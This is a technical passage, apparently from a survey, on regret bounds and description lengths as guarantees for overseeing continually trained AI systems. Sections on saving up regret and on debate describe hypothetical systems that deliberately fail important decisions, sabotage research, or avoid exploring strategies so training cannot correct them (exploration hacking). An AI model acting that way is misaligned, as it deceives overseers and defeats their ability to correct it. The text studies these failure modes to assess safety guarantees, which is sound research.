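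That bound assumes k = 1, so the system learns from each decision before it makes the next. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) describes a simple method for longer delays, introduced by Weinberger and Ordentlich in 2002. The learner runs k copies of the algorithm and uses them in turn. Each copy plays only T/k of the T rounds and receives its feedback before its next turn, so it runs as if there were no delay. If one copy has regret c√T over T rounds, the k copies together have regret k × c√(T/k) = c√(kT). When delays vary, the learner starts a new copy whenever all existing ones are still waiting for feedback.

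Delay therefore multiplies the regret by √k, whereas Christiano's goal allows a factor of k. Under full information, no algorithm can improve on √k in the worst case, because an opponent can hold the losses constant for k rounds and then change them just as the learner finds them out. The table gives the average excess loss per decision for ρ = 1 and a million decisions. The last two columns use Christiano's factor k with the same constant.

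| Delay k | 100 bits | 10,000 bits | 100 bits, factor k | 10,000 bits, factor k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | 0.059 | 0.006 | 0.059 |
| 10 | 0.019 | 0.186 | 0.059 | 0.589 |
| 100 | 0.059 | 0.589 | 0.589 | no guarantee |
| 1,000 | 0.186 | no guarantee | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 10,000 | 0.589 | no guarantee | no guarantee | no guarantee |

The average excess loss in the first two columns is 0.59 × √(b/N), where N = T/k is roughly the number of times the system has retrained. How many decisions it makes between retrainings doesn't matter. At the pace of Cursor's Composer model, one retraining every five hours, guaranteeing an excess loss of 0.1 against a 100-bit policy would take about 3,500 retrainings, or two years. A guarantee of 0.01 would take almost 200 years, and so would a guarantee of 0.1 against a 10,000-bit policy.

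Delay does much less harm when the rounds are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Joulani and colleagues show that delay then only adds an amount of order k to the regret. For k = 1,000, the regret against the short policy would be about 7,000 if the hidden constant is about one, compared with 186,000 in the worst case. But an overseer who relies on this result assumes that the distribution of inputs never changes, and the reason for wanting an online guarantee was to cope with change.

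It also helps if the trusted policy rarely loses. Van der Hoeven and Cesa-Bianchi (2021), in *Nonstochastic Bandits and Experts with Arm-Dependent Delays*, prove a bound that accepts any prior and needs no advance knowledge of the policy's length. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the regret is at most

√((ln(1/w) + ln T) × S).

S is the sum of the policy's losses, each multiplied by one plus the number of its earlier losses that have not yet arrived. If the 100-bit policy loses only 1,000 in total and k is 10,000, the bound is about 29,000, or 0.029 per decision, compared with 0.589 in the table. For policies that the learner must try one at a time, the reported lower bound has separate terms for exploration and delay. With 2^b policies, the delay term grows only with the square root of b, and exploration remains the main obstacle.

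All these figures assume that the overseer can score outputs the system did not choose. If the overseer can score only the chosen output (bandit feedback) and there are ten possible outputs, the bounds without delay are about six times as high.

### Loss that nobody measures, and policies that nobody has

The bound covers only measured loss, so it does not cover decisions that nobody scores, and a system can satisfy it by exploiting the evaluator's mistakes. Christiano's essay on Arbital discusses a system that is trained on questions to which people know the answers and then has to answer questions to which they don't. Many rules fit the training examples, including "give the answer a person would give", and a regret bound on those examples does not favour the correct rule. If people can't produce data that would distinguish the right answer from their own, they also can't test which of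 the two the system gives. More unlabelled data can reduce the feedback a learner needs, but the learner still needs some.

The bound also limits the system's loss only relative to the losses of the policies on the list. Suppose the best 100-bit policy loses 0.3 per decision and the best 10,000-bit policy loses 0.2. Without delay, comparison with the short policy guarantees that the system loses at most 0.306 per decision, and comparison with the long one guarantees at most 0.259. With a delay of ten, these limits become 0.319 and 0.386, so the short policy gives the better guarantee even though it performs worse. If every policy short enough to give a useful bound does the job badly, the system may too.

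One reply is that a short policy can acquire a lot of knowledge, because it may include a learning algorithm. Christiano notes that a system that competes with every strategy a human could carry out must also make good use of unlabelled data, since a human would. Whether the policies an overseer wants are short enough depends on how many bits a trained policy takes, which has to be measured.

### Saving up regret for the decisions that matter

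A bound on total regret does not limit which decisions the regret comes from. Suppose that 1,000 of the million decisions are important and the rest are trivial, but the loss on every decision is between 0 and 1. The regret bound against a 100-bit policy is 5,900, so the system could get every important decision wrong and still satisfy the bound.

The Arbital essay describes how this could get worse. Suppose a predictor is as good as a human in general and much better at some trivial detail that looks random to people. It records a "point" each time it predicts the detail correctly. When someone uses it for an important decision, it uses up a point and gives a completely wrong answer, so its total score remains as good as a human's. If the system in the example beats the trusted policy by 0.01 on each trivial decision, it collects almost 10,000 points, about ten times as many as it needs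 to ruin all the important decisions.

An overseer who can tell which decisions matter could weight the losses. If a trivial decision counts for a thousandth of an important one, the same skill at trivial decisions reduces the weighted loss by only about 10. The regret bound for exponential weights then depends on the sum of the squared weights, which is about 1,000, so the bound falls to 186. The system can therefore make at most about 200 more mistakes on the important decisions than the trusted policy makes. For a 10,000-bit policy, the bound is 1,860, which exceeds the number of important decisions. For a b-bit policy, there must be more than about 0.35 × b important decisions before the bound limits anything.

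Christiano instead proposes adding simple modifications of the system itself to the comparator class, such as a person who consults the system but makes the important decisions independently. If the system is wasting its abilities, this combination does much better than the system alone, so low regret against the combination rules out the waste. Christiano calls the approach unsatisfying, and considers the behaviour it guards against very unnatural.

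The remedy works better than this verdict suggests, at least for exponential weights and its relatives. One possible policy copies the system except on important decisions, where it follows the 100-bit policy. With a rule for recognising importance, it might take 300 bits. It has the same loss as the system on unimportant decisions, so the system can't gain an advantage over it there. (The policy copies a learner that itself averages over policies, but this is harmless, because adding copies of an average doesn't change the average.) The general bound is still useless, at 10,200. But the bound for AdaNormalHedge, which needs no tuning, depends on how much the two losses differ. Here they differ in at most 1,000 rounds, so the bound is about 800. With 10,000 important decisions it would be about 2,500, a quarter of them, which is still a weak guarantee.

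### Asking before acting

When a single mistake can be ruinous, the learner needs to find out about dangerous actions without trying them. Several researchers have studied learners that can ask a person instead.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a learner that imitates a demonstrator. The learner starts with a prior over possible demonstrator policies, for instance one that gives each program weight 2^(−length), and updates it whenever the demonstrator acts.

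1. It keeps the policies it takes seriously. These are the ones whose current weight is at least α times the combined weight of all policies that rank as high or higher, where α is a small number the designer picks.
2. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of these policies gives to that action.
3. It acts with these lowest probabilities. They usually sum to less than one, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to act.

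If three policies give the actions "send" and "wait" the probabilities (0.7, 0.3), (0.6, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5), the learner sends with probability 0.5, waits with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.2.

Let w be the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy. With probability at least 1 − α/w, that policy is always among those the learner considers, so setting α = w/100 makes this at least 99 per cent likely. As long as this holds, the learner never chooses an action with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. If we also count the rounds in which the learner asks the demonstrator to act, an action is at most twice as likely as it would be under the demonstrator alone, and an action the demonstrator would never take still has zero probability. This part of the guarantee doesn't weaken as the true policy gets longer, provided that α shrinks in proportion to w.

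Cohen and colleagues limit how often the learner asks questions by bounding the expected sum, over all rounds, of the cubed probability of asking. The bound is the number of actions times α^(−3) × (24/w + 12). Because α must be smaller than w, this grows as the fourth power of 1/w, or 2^(4b). With two actions and α = w/100, it is about 5 × 10^19 for a demonstrator of 10 bits and 10^128 for one of 100 bits, while the sum over a million rounds can't exceed a million. The bound is finite, so the learner must ask less and less in the long run, but it is too large to be useful for predicting when.

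In practice the learner may ask far fewer questions than the bound allows. The paper includes a simulation of a travel agency in which the demonstrator recommends restaurants to three clients, who leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. There are 531,441 possible demonstrators, which is 19 bits each if they have equal weight. Over 32,768 rounds, about three eighths of which called for a recommendation, the learner asked 487 times on average, or in about 4 per cent of the rounds that called for one. No client left in any of the 20 runs. The theoretical bound for this case is about 10^50. It is so much larger because it covers the worst case, a long list of candidates that agree almost everywhere and drop out one at a time. If half the candidates by weight disagree with each answer instead, the true policy's weight doubles every time, and 100 bits take only about 100 answers.

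The demonstrator's policy also has to be on the learner's list, and a human demonstrator will not match any program exactly. The designer has to guess w to set α. The paper names these two requirements as its main weaknesses.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses similarity between situations instead of Bayesian updating. The payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the learner tries to maximise the product of these chances. It never sees the payoffs, only the mentor's answers when it asks. The central assumption is that advice carries over to similar situations, so that taking an action the mentor recommended in a different situation lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance between the two situations.

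This assumption alone is not enough. Suppose the situations are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections, each with its own safe action. Describing the mentor's policy takes one bit per section, or 10,000 bits. A wrong action adds at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of catastrophe, and 1 in 40,000 on average. A learner that asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored and guesses wrong in about 450,000 rounds. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor never causes one. To do much better, the learner has to ask about as many questions as the policy has bits.

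For classes of limited complexity, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose total regret goes to zero as the number of rounds grows, while the share of rounds in which it asks the mentor shrinks. It runs exponential weights on the mentor's answers, which keeps the number of mistakes low. It also asks whenever no earlier answer from a similar enough situation supports its intended action, which keeps each mistake small. The regret is of order d × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × ln T, where T is the number of rounds, n is the number of features describing a situation, and d measures the class's complexity and is at most b for a class of 2^b policies. With 100-bit policies and a single feature, this is about 14 after a million rounds, too large to limit a probability, which can't exceed one anyway. With ten features, the number of questions in a million rounds is of order 720,000. The running time also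 grows at least in proportion to the number of policies the algorithm tracks.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the method to environments where actions have permanent effects and the learner must also earn reward. They compare the learner with the mentor on the path the mentor would have followed, so the guarantee concerns policy regret. In the heaven and hell example, the learner can ask which action leads where. The proof relies on the learner never seeing payoffs, so its behaviour satisfies the earlier bound for every admissible payoff function at once, including functions that represent the chance of reaching particular states. Regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than T, but again only slightly more slowly when there are many features. With ten features, the regret is of order T^(21/22),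 or about 530,000 for a million rounds.

### Debate with continued training

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that applies Christiano's goal to an AI research agent. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper, after which its developers reset the datacentre. It learns by debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer or a proposed action and a model that simulates a human judge decides who wins. The argument has four steps: training has brought the debaters close to optimal play; such play limits the agent's mistakes to at most a fraction ε′ of cases; continued training keeps the error rate from drifting above a somewhat higher level, ε; and the setting can tolerate that many errors.

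The evaluator's mistakes add a term to the regret bound, which becomes of order

ρk√T + ρε′T.

The new term grows in proportion to T, so more training does not reduce the average loss below ρε′. With ε′ at 1 per cent, no delay and the ideal figures for a 100-bit policy, the new term becomes the larger of the two after about 350,000 decisions.

Nobody knows where the evaluator goes wrong, so Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible. The setting is safe if sabotage would take more bad actions than the agent can take before the reset. An agent that takes 10,000 actions at an error rate of 1 per cent makes about 100 errors, so sabotage would have to require clearly more than 100 bad actions. The count also depends on successive runs being unable to coordinate, and it is not yet clear what should count as a single action.

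The largest admitted gap is exploration hacking, where a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. The bandit bounds exclude this because EXP4 itself draws each action at random with known probabilities. But when a neural network generates its own attempts, it controls the exploration. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to guarantee that a model explores enough, and they expect reliable human judgement to be among the hardest parts too. They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. In a high-stakes setting it fails because even a few errors are too many and because retraining comes too late. One idea for such settings is to run the debate on candidate actions before the agent takes any of them.

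### A reference model is a prior over outputs

Developers who train language models on people's preferences do not keep a list of policies, but they do use something that resembles a prior. In a common procedure, the current model writes several responses to a prompt and a person picks the best. The developer then fits a reward model to all the choices so far and moves to a new policy, under which the probability of each response is proportional to

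reference probability × exp(η × estimated reward).

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Online Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) analyses a procedure in which the new policy maximises expected reward minus 1/η times the KL divergence from the reference model, which is the model before preference training. The formula for the new policy is that of exponential weights, with the reference model as the prior and the estimated reward in place of the negative loss. But the prior is over responses to a single prompt, and the KL penalty applies again at every prompt.

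A prior over policies and a KL penalty towards a reference model can rank policies in opposite ways. Suppose a 100-bit policy always gives a response that has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model. The prior penalises this policy once, by 69 nats. The KL penalty, before division by η, is 13.8 nats at every prompt, or 13.8 million nats over a million prompts. By contrast, a table that covers 10,000 recurring prompts and picks, without any pattern, one of two equally likely responses for each takes 10,000 bits to describe as a policy. Its KL penalty is only 0.69 nats per prompt, a twentieth of the penalty for the short policy. Staying close to a reference model therefore favours outputs that are likely under that model, whether or not a simple rule produces them. A response with zero probability under the reference model can never appear, however high its reward.

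Recent theoretical work evaluates such training by KL-regularised regret, which is how far a policy's expected reward minus its KL penalty falls below that of the policy that is optimal for the true reward. Earlier work that Kang summarises showed that this regret grows only with the logarithm of T. Kang proves that if one counts only the response the reward model ranks first, the total regret stays below a constant however long training continues. The result also covers direct preference optimisation, which does not use a separate reward model. The two measures differ because a randomised policy's probabilities depend on the exact reward estimates, so small errors in those estimates still add to the KL-regularised regret after the ranking is correct.

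These rates are much better than √T, but they need stronger assumptions. The prompts must be independent draws from a fixed distribution, the true reward function must belong to the class the developer fits, and the best response to each prompt must beat all others by a fixed margin. The constant can also be very large. With two responses per prompt, η = 1, rewards between −1 and 1, and a difference of 0.1 in average log loss between the true reward function and any that picks wrong responses, Kang's formula gives hundreds of millions of rounds' worth of regret. The constant depends on the logarithm of the number of distinguishable reward functions, just as the bounds for exponential weights depend on the logarithm of the number of policies, so the relevant complexity here is that of the reward function.

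## Measurements of how many bits a trained policy takes

The 100-bit and 10,000-bit policies in the running example were invented. Trained networks have up to billions of parameters, and the number of bits needed to describe one depends on the code. A designer may use any code that satisfies Kraft's inequality, because the proof for exponential weights uses only a policy's prior weight. If the designer gives a one-bit codeword to a program with a million lines, the guarantee against that program is as strong as against any other one-bit policy.

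### Scarcity instead of simplicity

Shalizi's (2010) *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* makes this objection to a related theorem about learning from examples. The theorem is that if a rule with a short description classifies all the training examples correctly, it will probably do well on new ones. Many people take this as a proof of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest theory that fits. Shalizi accepts the theorem but argues that it doesn't depend on simplicity. There are few short strings, so a search among them covers few rules, and it is unlikely that a bad one will fit all the examples by chance.

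Shalizi's example uses extremely long rules. It numbers all possible rules and keeps only those whose number is m^(m^m) for some prime m up to the number of examples. With 1,000 examples, that leaves 168 rules. A rule that is wrong 1 per cent of the time has a probability of about 0.00004 of getting all 1,000 examples right. The chance that at least one of the 168 rules is this bad or worse and still gets every example right is therefore at most about 0.7 per cent. Yet the number of the rule for m = 7 already has 2.3 million binary digits.

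The example is weaker than the argument, because a programming language can express m^(m^m) briefly. But 168 long programs picked at random would illustrate the argument equally well, and most of those have no short description in any ordinary language. Someone who fixes the list in advance can still refer to each one with eight bits.

Grünwald agrees that the mathematics is about the size of a collection, not the complexity of its members, but rejects three common views of such priors. One is that every method with a prior is Bayesian. He says the algorithms only resemble Bayesian ones, and that purely Bayesian algorithms can fail badly in some of these settings.

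A change of prior can make any single hypothesis simple, but not every hypothesis in a large set, so description length is not entirely arbitrary. Suppose each coefficient of a polynomial has 1,000 possible values. There are then a million straight lines and a billion quadratics, so 20 bits are enough to describe any line, while most quadratics need close to 30 bits under any code. Grünwald also argues that even the right prior would not make these methods fully objective, since someone must still choose which small subset of hypotheses to favour.

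### Changing the language

The invariance theorem is the usual reply to the charge that the choice of language is arbitrary. If an interpreter for language A takes c bits in language B, any program in A becomes a program in B that is at most c bits longer. Description lengths in any two general-purpose languages therefore differ by at most a constant. This holds even for a language with 168 random programs built in, but its interpreter must contain those programs, so c is large.

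Under logarithmic loss, a change of language thus adds at most c bits to the regret bound. For other losses, the effect depends on the policy's length. With an interpreter of 10,000 bits, the ideal bound over a million decisions can rise from 5,900 to 59,200 for a 100-bit policy. For a million-bit policy, it can rise only from 588,700 to 591,600. The constant is negligible only for policies so long that the guarantee was already poor.

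Even a tiny constant can be ruinous for an agent whose actions determine what it sees. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) study the idealised agent AIXI, whose prior over all computable environments comes from a universal Turing machine, which serves as the programming language. Changing the machine adds only a constant number of errors in pure prediction, but Leike and Hutter show that no such theorem can hold for AIXI.

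A "dogmatic prior" can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy π. Suppose rewards are scaled so that the best possible future is worth 1 and the worst 0.

1. The designer mixes the ordinary prior with one extra environment, which gets about 1,000 times as much weight. It behaves like the ordinary mixture of environments while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation.
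2. While the agent follows π, both parts of the mixture predict the same observations, so no evidence ever changes their relative weights.
3. A deviation pays only if the extra environment is not the real one, so its expected value is below 0.001.
4. The agent therefore sticks to π as long as π promises more than 0.001.

The machine behind this prior needs only ten extra bits to run the ordinary machine. In a prediction task where π gets every third bit right, AIXI with the dogmatic prior also gets only a third right, which is worse than random guessing. Under full information, a learner with a bad prior over policies recovers because it keeps scoring the policies it does not follow, but the dogmatic agent never collects the evidence that would correct it. Leike and Hutter attribute this to a lack of exploration and note that adding exploration can alleviate it.

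Researchers have also tried to single out a natural machine. One idea is to require short interpreters to and from a reference machine, but then someone has to choose the reference machine. Müller tried in 2010 to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the stationary distribution this required does not exist. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) addresses the same problem for neural networks, where the prior over weights also looks arbitrary. It proves that asymptotically optimal codes exist for one type of Transformer, the architecture behind current language models. This limits the arbitrariness in theory, but anyone who measures a particular network still has to pick a code and specify what the decoder already has.

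### Describing a network by its training

The obvious code for a network lists its weights. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) compared this code with several alternatives on two standard sets of labelled images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). Alice and Bob both have the images, but only Alice has the labels, and the paper measured how many bits she must send to tell Bob the labels. Without any learning, this takes 199,000 bits for MNIST and 166,000 for CIFAR-10.

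Alice could train a network, send its weights and then send corrections to its predictions. With 32 bits per weight, this takes far more bits than sending the plain labels. The prequential code avoids sending weights. Alice sends the first few labels in full, and she and Bob train identical networks on them, using the same random seed. Alice then uses the network's predictions to send the next labels in fewer bits, both retrain on everything sent so far, and the process repeats. At the end, Bob has the labels and the trained network.

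| Code | MNIST, bits | CIFAR-10, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Labels without a model | 199,000 | 166,000 |
| Weights at 32 bits each | over 8.6 million | over 428 million |
| Weights after network compression | over 400,000 | over 14 million |
| Variational code (imprecise weights) | 22,200 | 89,000 |
| Prequential code | 4,100 | 45,300 |

The networks used for the last row classified 99.5 and 93.3 per cent of new images correctly, so the short codes came from accurate models. The figures for plain and compressed weights leave out the corrections, so the true totals are even higher. Blier and Ollivier also prove that no code can shorten random labels by more than a few bits, except with small probability, so a short code is evidence that the network has found a real pattern.

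The prequential code encodes the labels as well as the network. To isolate the network's bits, one can subtract the bits that the labels would take if Bob had the final network from the start. This difference is the training algorithm's regret against the final network under logarithmic loss. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses it to estimate how much a model has learned from its data. The estimate was long only a heuristic, since nobody had shown how to decode a network from that many bits. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (October 2026) proves that this regret is an upper bound on a description length of the parameters. The theorem's prior is the distribution over trained parameters that the training algorithm produces on the given inputs, so the description length assumes that the algorithm and the inputs are already known.

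Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Requential Coding* that the full prequential code is wasteful for language models because it must reproduce the exact training text, including the unpredictable details from which the model learns nothing. Their alternative uses a teacher, which trains on real text, and a student, which is the model to be described.

1. The student generates a numbered series of candidate texts, using a random seed that the decoder also has.
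2. The teacher picks one, by a rule that makes the chosen text a random sample from the teacher's own distribution.
3. The code records only the number of the chosen text, and the student trains on that text.

The number identifying the chosen candidate takes about as many bits as the KL divergence between teacher and student. If the teacher and student agree, the first candidate can be used and the message is almost empty. The decoder can rebuild the student from these numbers alone, without the teacher or the real text.

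For language models with a compute-optimal balance of size and data, the student's code takes about 1 bit per parameter. Such models have about 20 training tokens (pieces of words) per parameter, so the code takes about a twentieth of a bit per training token. Qiu and colleagues also find that among models with equal loss, the larger ones have shorter codes. A billion-parameter model still takes about a billion bits, 100,000 times as many as the longer policy in the running example.

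### Code lengths in generalisation bounds

Another group of measurements comes from attempts to prove that language models do more than memorise. These use a classic bound for a loss between 0 and 1. With high probability, a model's loss on new examples exceeds its loss on m training examples by at most

√((ln(1/w) + a small constant)/(2m)),

where w is the model's prior weight. Apart from the constant, this is the same expression as the ideal regret per round after m rounds. A code short enough for one guarantee is therefore also short enough for the other at the same sample size.

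Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, proved the first generalization bounds for language models that were better than random guessing. They trained versions of GPT-2, an early language model, in which a short list of numbers determines all the changes from the random starting weights. For the version with 124 million parameters, they proved an expected loss of at most 12.1 bits per token, compared with 15.6 for random guessing. The ordinary model had a lower measured loss of 4.4, but it takes so many bits to describe that its bound was 70.8, which is useless. The compressible model often wrote ungrammatical text.

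In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) counted each token, instead of each document, as an example. With 1.2 trillion tokens, they could use codes billions of bits long. This let them apply the bound to LLaMA 2, a family of models in practical use, after rounding the weights to 2 bits each.

| Model | Approximate code length | Penalty for length | Bound on wrong next-token predictions |
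|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 14 billion bits | 6 points | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 140 billion bits | 20 points | 58.3% |

The code lengths here assume exactly 2 bits per parameter, and the penalties follow from the formula. The larger model predicts the data better but has a worse bound because its code is longer. The result bounds the average loss when the next token is redrawn after each context in the data, but not the loss on new contexts. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) shows that the gap between training and test loss shrinks as compute-optimal models grow, partly because the information stored per parameter appears to fall. The codes used by Qiu and colleagues tighten these bounds further.

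### Reasoning with 13 parameters

Fine-tuning can change an existing model using very few bits. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 mathematical word problems. Their method, TinyLoRA, freezes all the original weights and adds to each weight matrix a correction built from that matrix's main directions and a few fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the coefficients of the random matrices, and all the weight matrices can share the same coefficients. The main experiment used 13 coefficients, stored at 16 bits each, so the whole update takes 208 bits, or 26 bytes.

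| Trained parameters | Bits | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Accuracy after supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 208 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 1,920 | 95% | 84% |

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem several times and gets a reward for correct answers. In supervised training, it learns to reproduce worked solutions. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model trained on worked solutions has to store many of their irrelevant details, while a reward carries at most one bit per attempt.

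That argument also limits the description length for any amount of fine-tuning. With three passes over 7,500 problems and four attempts at each, the model receives 90,000 one-bit rewards. Someone who has the original model, the problems, the training program and its random seed could replay the training run from those 90,000 bits. So even if training changed all 7.6 billion parameters, describing the trained model would take at most about 90,000 bits beyond what that person already has. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) likewise favours prequential codes for fine-tuning, because it is unclear how the number of parameters relates to effective complexity.

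The gain on GSM8K depends on the baseline. For a second experiment, which used harder training problems, the same paper lists the untrained model at 88.2 per cent on GSM8K, a figure taken from earlier work. Training 13 parameters raised this to 91.8 per cent, and full fine-tuning to 91.7. Harder problems are more informative, and average accuracy over six benchmarks was 40.3 per cent before training, 50.1 with 13 parameters, 53.2 with 196 and 55.2 after full fine-tuning. The 13 parameters therefore gave about two thirds of the full improvement. Results were weaker for Llama models, which needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models. All the tests were in mathematics.

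*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) used such updates to derive accuracy guarantees for tasks in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. Because the bound counts only the bits of the final update, they first trained a teacher without tight limits on its size and then trained a TinyLoRA student to imitate it. The students kept 84 to 97 per cent of the teachers' accuracy, and their updates were on average 14,796 times more compressible. The guaranteed accuracies were within 6 to 11 per cent of the measured ones. These figures are plausible for updates of this size, since the formula gives a penalty of about 10 percentage points for 208 bits and 7,500 examples. Above roughly 21,600 bits, the penalty exceeds 100 percentage points and the bound no longer guarantees any accuracy.

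### What the pretrained model supplies

A code only needs to describe what the decoder does not already have. The trained policy takes 208 bits for a decoder that already has the pretrained Qwen model. A decoder that starts with nothing would also need the pretrained model, which would take 7.6 billion bits even at 1 bit per parameter. Morris and colleagues suggest that the pretrained model already has the knowledge needed to solve the problems, and that training may change only its style, for example by making it write longer solutions.

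Pretraining also shortens descriptions written in words. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) studies AI agents that must describe a machine learning strategy in a message of limited length, from which another program rebuilds the model. If every token is equally likely, 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 take 332 bits. The paper suggests using a language model as the prior over messages instead. If the language model gives each token a probability of one in eight, the same message takes 60 bits.

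The regret bound allows such codes, so a designer may build a pretrained model into the prior, provided that it is fixed before the decisions begin. But in generalisation bounds, the prior must not depend on the training examples. Morris and colleagues mention recent evidence that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining. If a base model has seen the examples used in the bound, the proof does not apply, however short the update.

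The small count comes with a narrower comparator class. A 208-bit update can select one of 2^208 policies, but all of them are slight variations on one base model, in directions set by random matrices. If no small update removes a habit of the base model, every policy in the class has that habit, so low regret does not require the learner to drop it.

### Measured lengths over a million decisions

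The next table puts measured lengths into the ideal bound under full information, √(T ln(1/w)/2), with losses between 0 and 1.

| Policy | What the decoder already has | Bits | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-parameter update | Pretrained model | 208 | 8,500 |
| MNIST classifier | Images and training program | 4,100 | 37,700 |
| Any result of the GSM8K training run | Pretrained model, problems and training program | 90,000 | 177,000 |
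| Smallest standard LoRA update | Pretrained model | 40 million | 3.7 million |
| Billion-parameter language model | Training program | 1 billion | 18.6 million |
| LLaMA2-7B at 2 bits per weight | Architecture | 14 billion | 70 million |

The last three bounds are vacuous because they exceed one million. TinyLoRA is derived from LoRA, a common fine-tuning method. At its smallest setting, LoRA trains about 2.5 million parameters on Qwen2.5-7B, according to *How Low Can You Go* (2026), and the table counts 16 bits for each. A LoRA-trained policy may still be simple, since the third row shows that the record of its training may be a far shorter description than the list of its weights.

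For the 13-parameter update, the bound on average excess loss is 0.0085 per decision. The bound requires a score for every policy's output, which is conceivable in mathematics because a program can check any answer, but no such program exists for most other writing. Without one, policies that write different texts become separate arms, and 2^208 arms are too many for a useful guarantee.

More decisions would, in principle, reduce the average excess loss. Getting it down to 0.1 for a policy of a billion bits takes about 35 billion decisions, with retraining after each. At Composer's pace of one retraining every five hours, this would take about 20 million years, compared with about four years for the 208-bit update.

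### Counting all the parameter settings that work

These counts describe one particular network, but many settings of the weights can produce nearly the same behaviour. The KL form of the full-information bound already allows for this by replacing the weight of one policy with the combined weight of its near-copies. Feder, Urbanke and Fogel (2025), in *The Universality Lens*, apply the idea to networks with far more parameters than training examples. Their learner averages the predictions of all parameter settings, starting from a nearly uniform prior. Its expected regret per observation under logarithmic loss is at most

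ε² + (1/n) × log₂(1/W),

where n is the number of observations and W is the total prior weight of all settings whose predictions are within ε² of the truth, measured by KL divergence per observation. The bound holds for every ε, so one can choose the best.

The proof starts from the learner's forecast, which is an average over all settings. Dropping the distant settings can only lower the probability this forecast gives to the data, and it leaves W times an average over the nearby settings. The factor W adds log₂(1/W) bits to the excess loss once, and the nearby settings add at most ε² per observation.

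A uniform prior over parameters may not be uniform over behaviours. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a slope between −1 and 1. One version has the slope as its only parameter, and the other uses the product of two parameters, a and b, as the slope. The table gives log₂(1/W) for the set of all parameter settings whose slope is within 0.01 of the target.

| Target slope | One parameter | Product of two parameters |
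|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 bits | 4.2 bits |
| 0.9 | 6.6 bits | 9.9 bits |

The second version has more parameters but a shorter description of a slope of 0, because a product is small whenever either factor is small. Feder and colleagues give a similar example with many linear layers in a row, which together are equivalent to a single matrix. A uniform prior over the layers' weights favours matrices with few large eigenvalues.

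The number of parameters therefore matters much less than the number of directions in parameter space that affect the predictions. If only k of the d directions affect them, the main terms of the total regret bound are (k/2) × (log₂ n + log₂ d) bits, where n is the number of observations. With a million observations, a billion parameters and 1,000 directions that affect the predictions, this is about 25,000 bits. Ten times as many parameters would add only about 1,700 bits if the number of such directions stayed the same. Storing all billion parameters at 16 bits each would take 16 billion bits.

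Finding W for a real network is hard. The variational code in Blier and Ollivier's comparison is also shorter when the weights can be imprecise, yet it was more than five times as long as the prequential code on MNIST. One possible reason is that it describes the good settings with a simple distribution around a single point, which may fit their true distribution poorly. Feder and colleagues cite studies in which many directions in a trained network's weight space hardly matter, but their own experiment is small and they call for more systematic evidence.

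Their theorem also concerns an average over all parameter settings, whereas developers normally train one network. Feder and colleagues argue that a noisy version of gradient descent draws settings with the right probabilities, so averaging several trained networks approximates that average. Experiments are needed to find out which policy an ordinary training run tends to produce. The main result also assumes that some parameter setting exactly reproduces the true source of the data. For an overseer, that source is whatever produces the training signal, including any systematic mistakes human raters make.

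## Constructed cases in which the shortest policy is or is not the wanted one

A simplicity prior favours short policies, but the policy an overseer wants may be short or long. Researchers have studied this mismatch mainly through invented cases, most of which use the same simple calculation. These cases can show how training might go wrong, but not how often it does.

### What a head start in bits is worth

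Exponential weights starts a policy of b bits at weight 2^(−b) and multiplies the weight by exp(−η × loss) after every round. If the wanted policy is d bits longer than a rival, the ratio of its weight to the rival's is therefore

2^(−d) × exp(η × A),

where A is the rival's total measured loss minus the wanted policy's. The wanted policy draws level when A = d ln 2/η. The table uses the learning rates from the running example that suit policies of 100 and 10,000 bits.

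| Extra bits d | Rival's head start in weight | Advantage A needed at η = 0.0235 | At η = 0.235 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 29 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 10^15 to 1 | 1,470 | 147 |
| 100 | 10^30 to 1 | 2,940 | 294 |
| 9,900 | 10^2980 to 1 | 291,000 | 29,100 |

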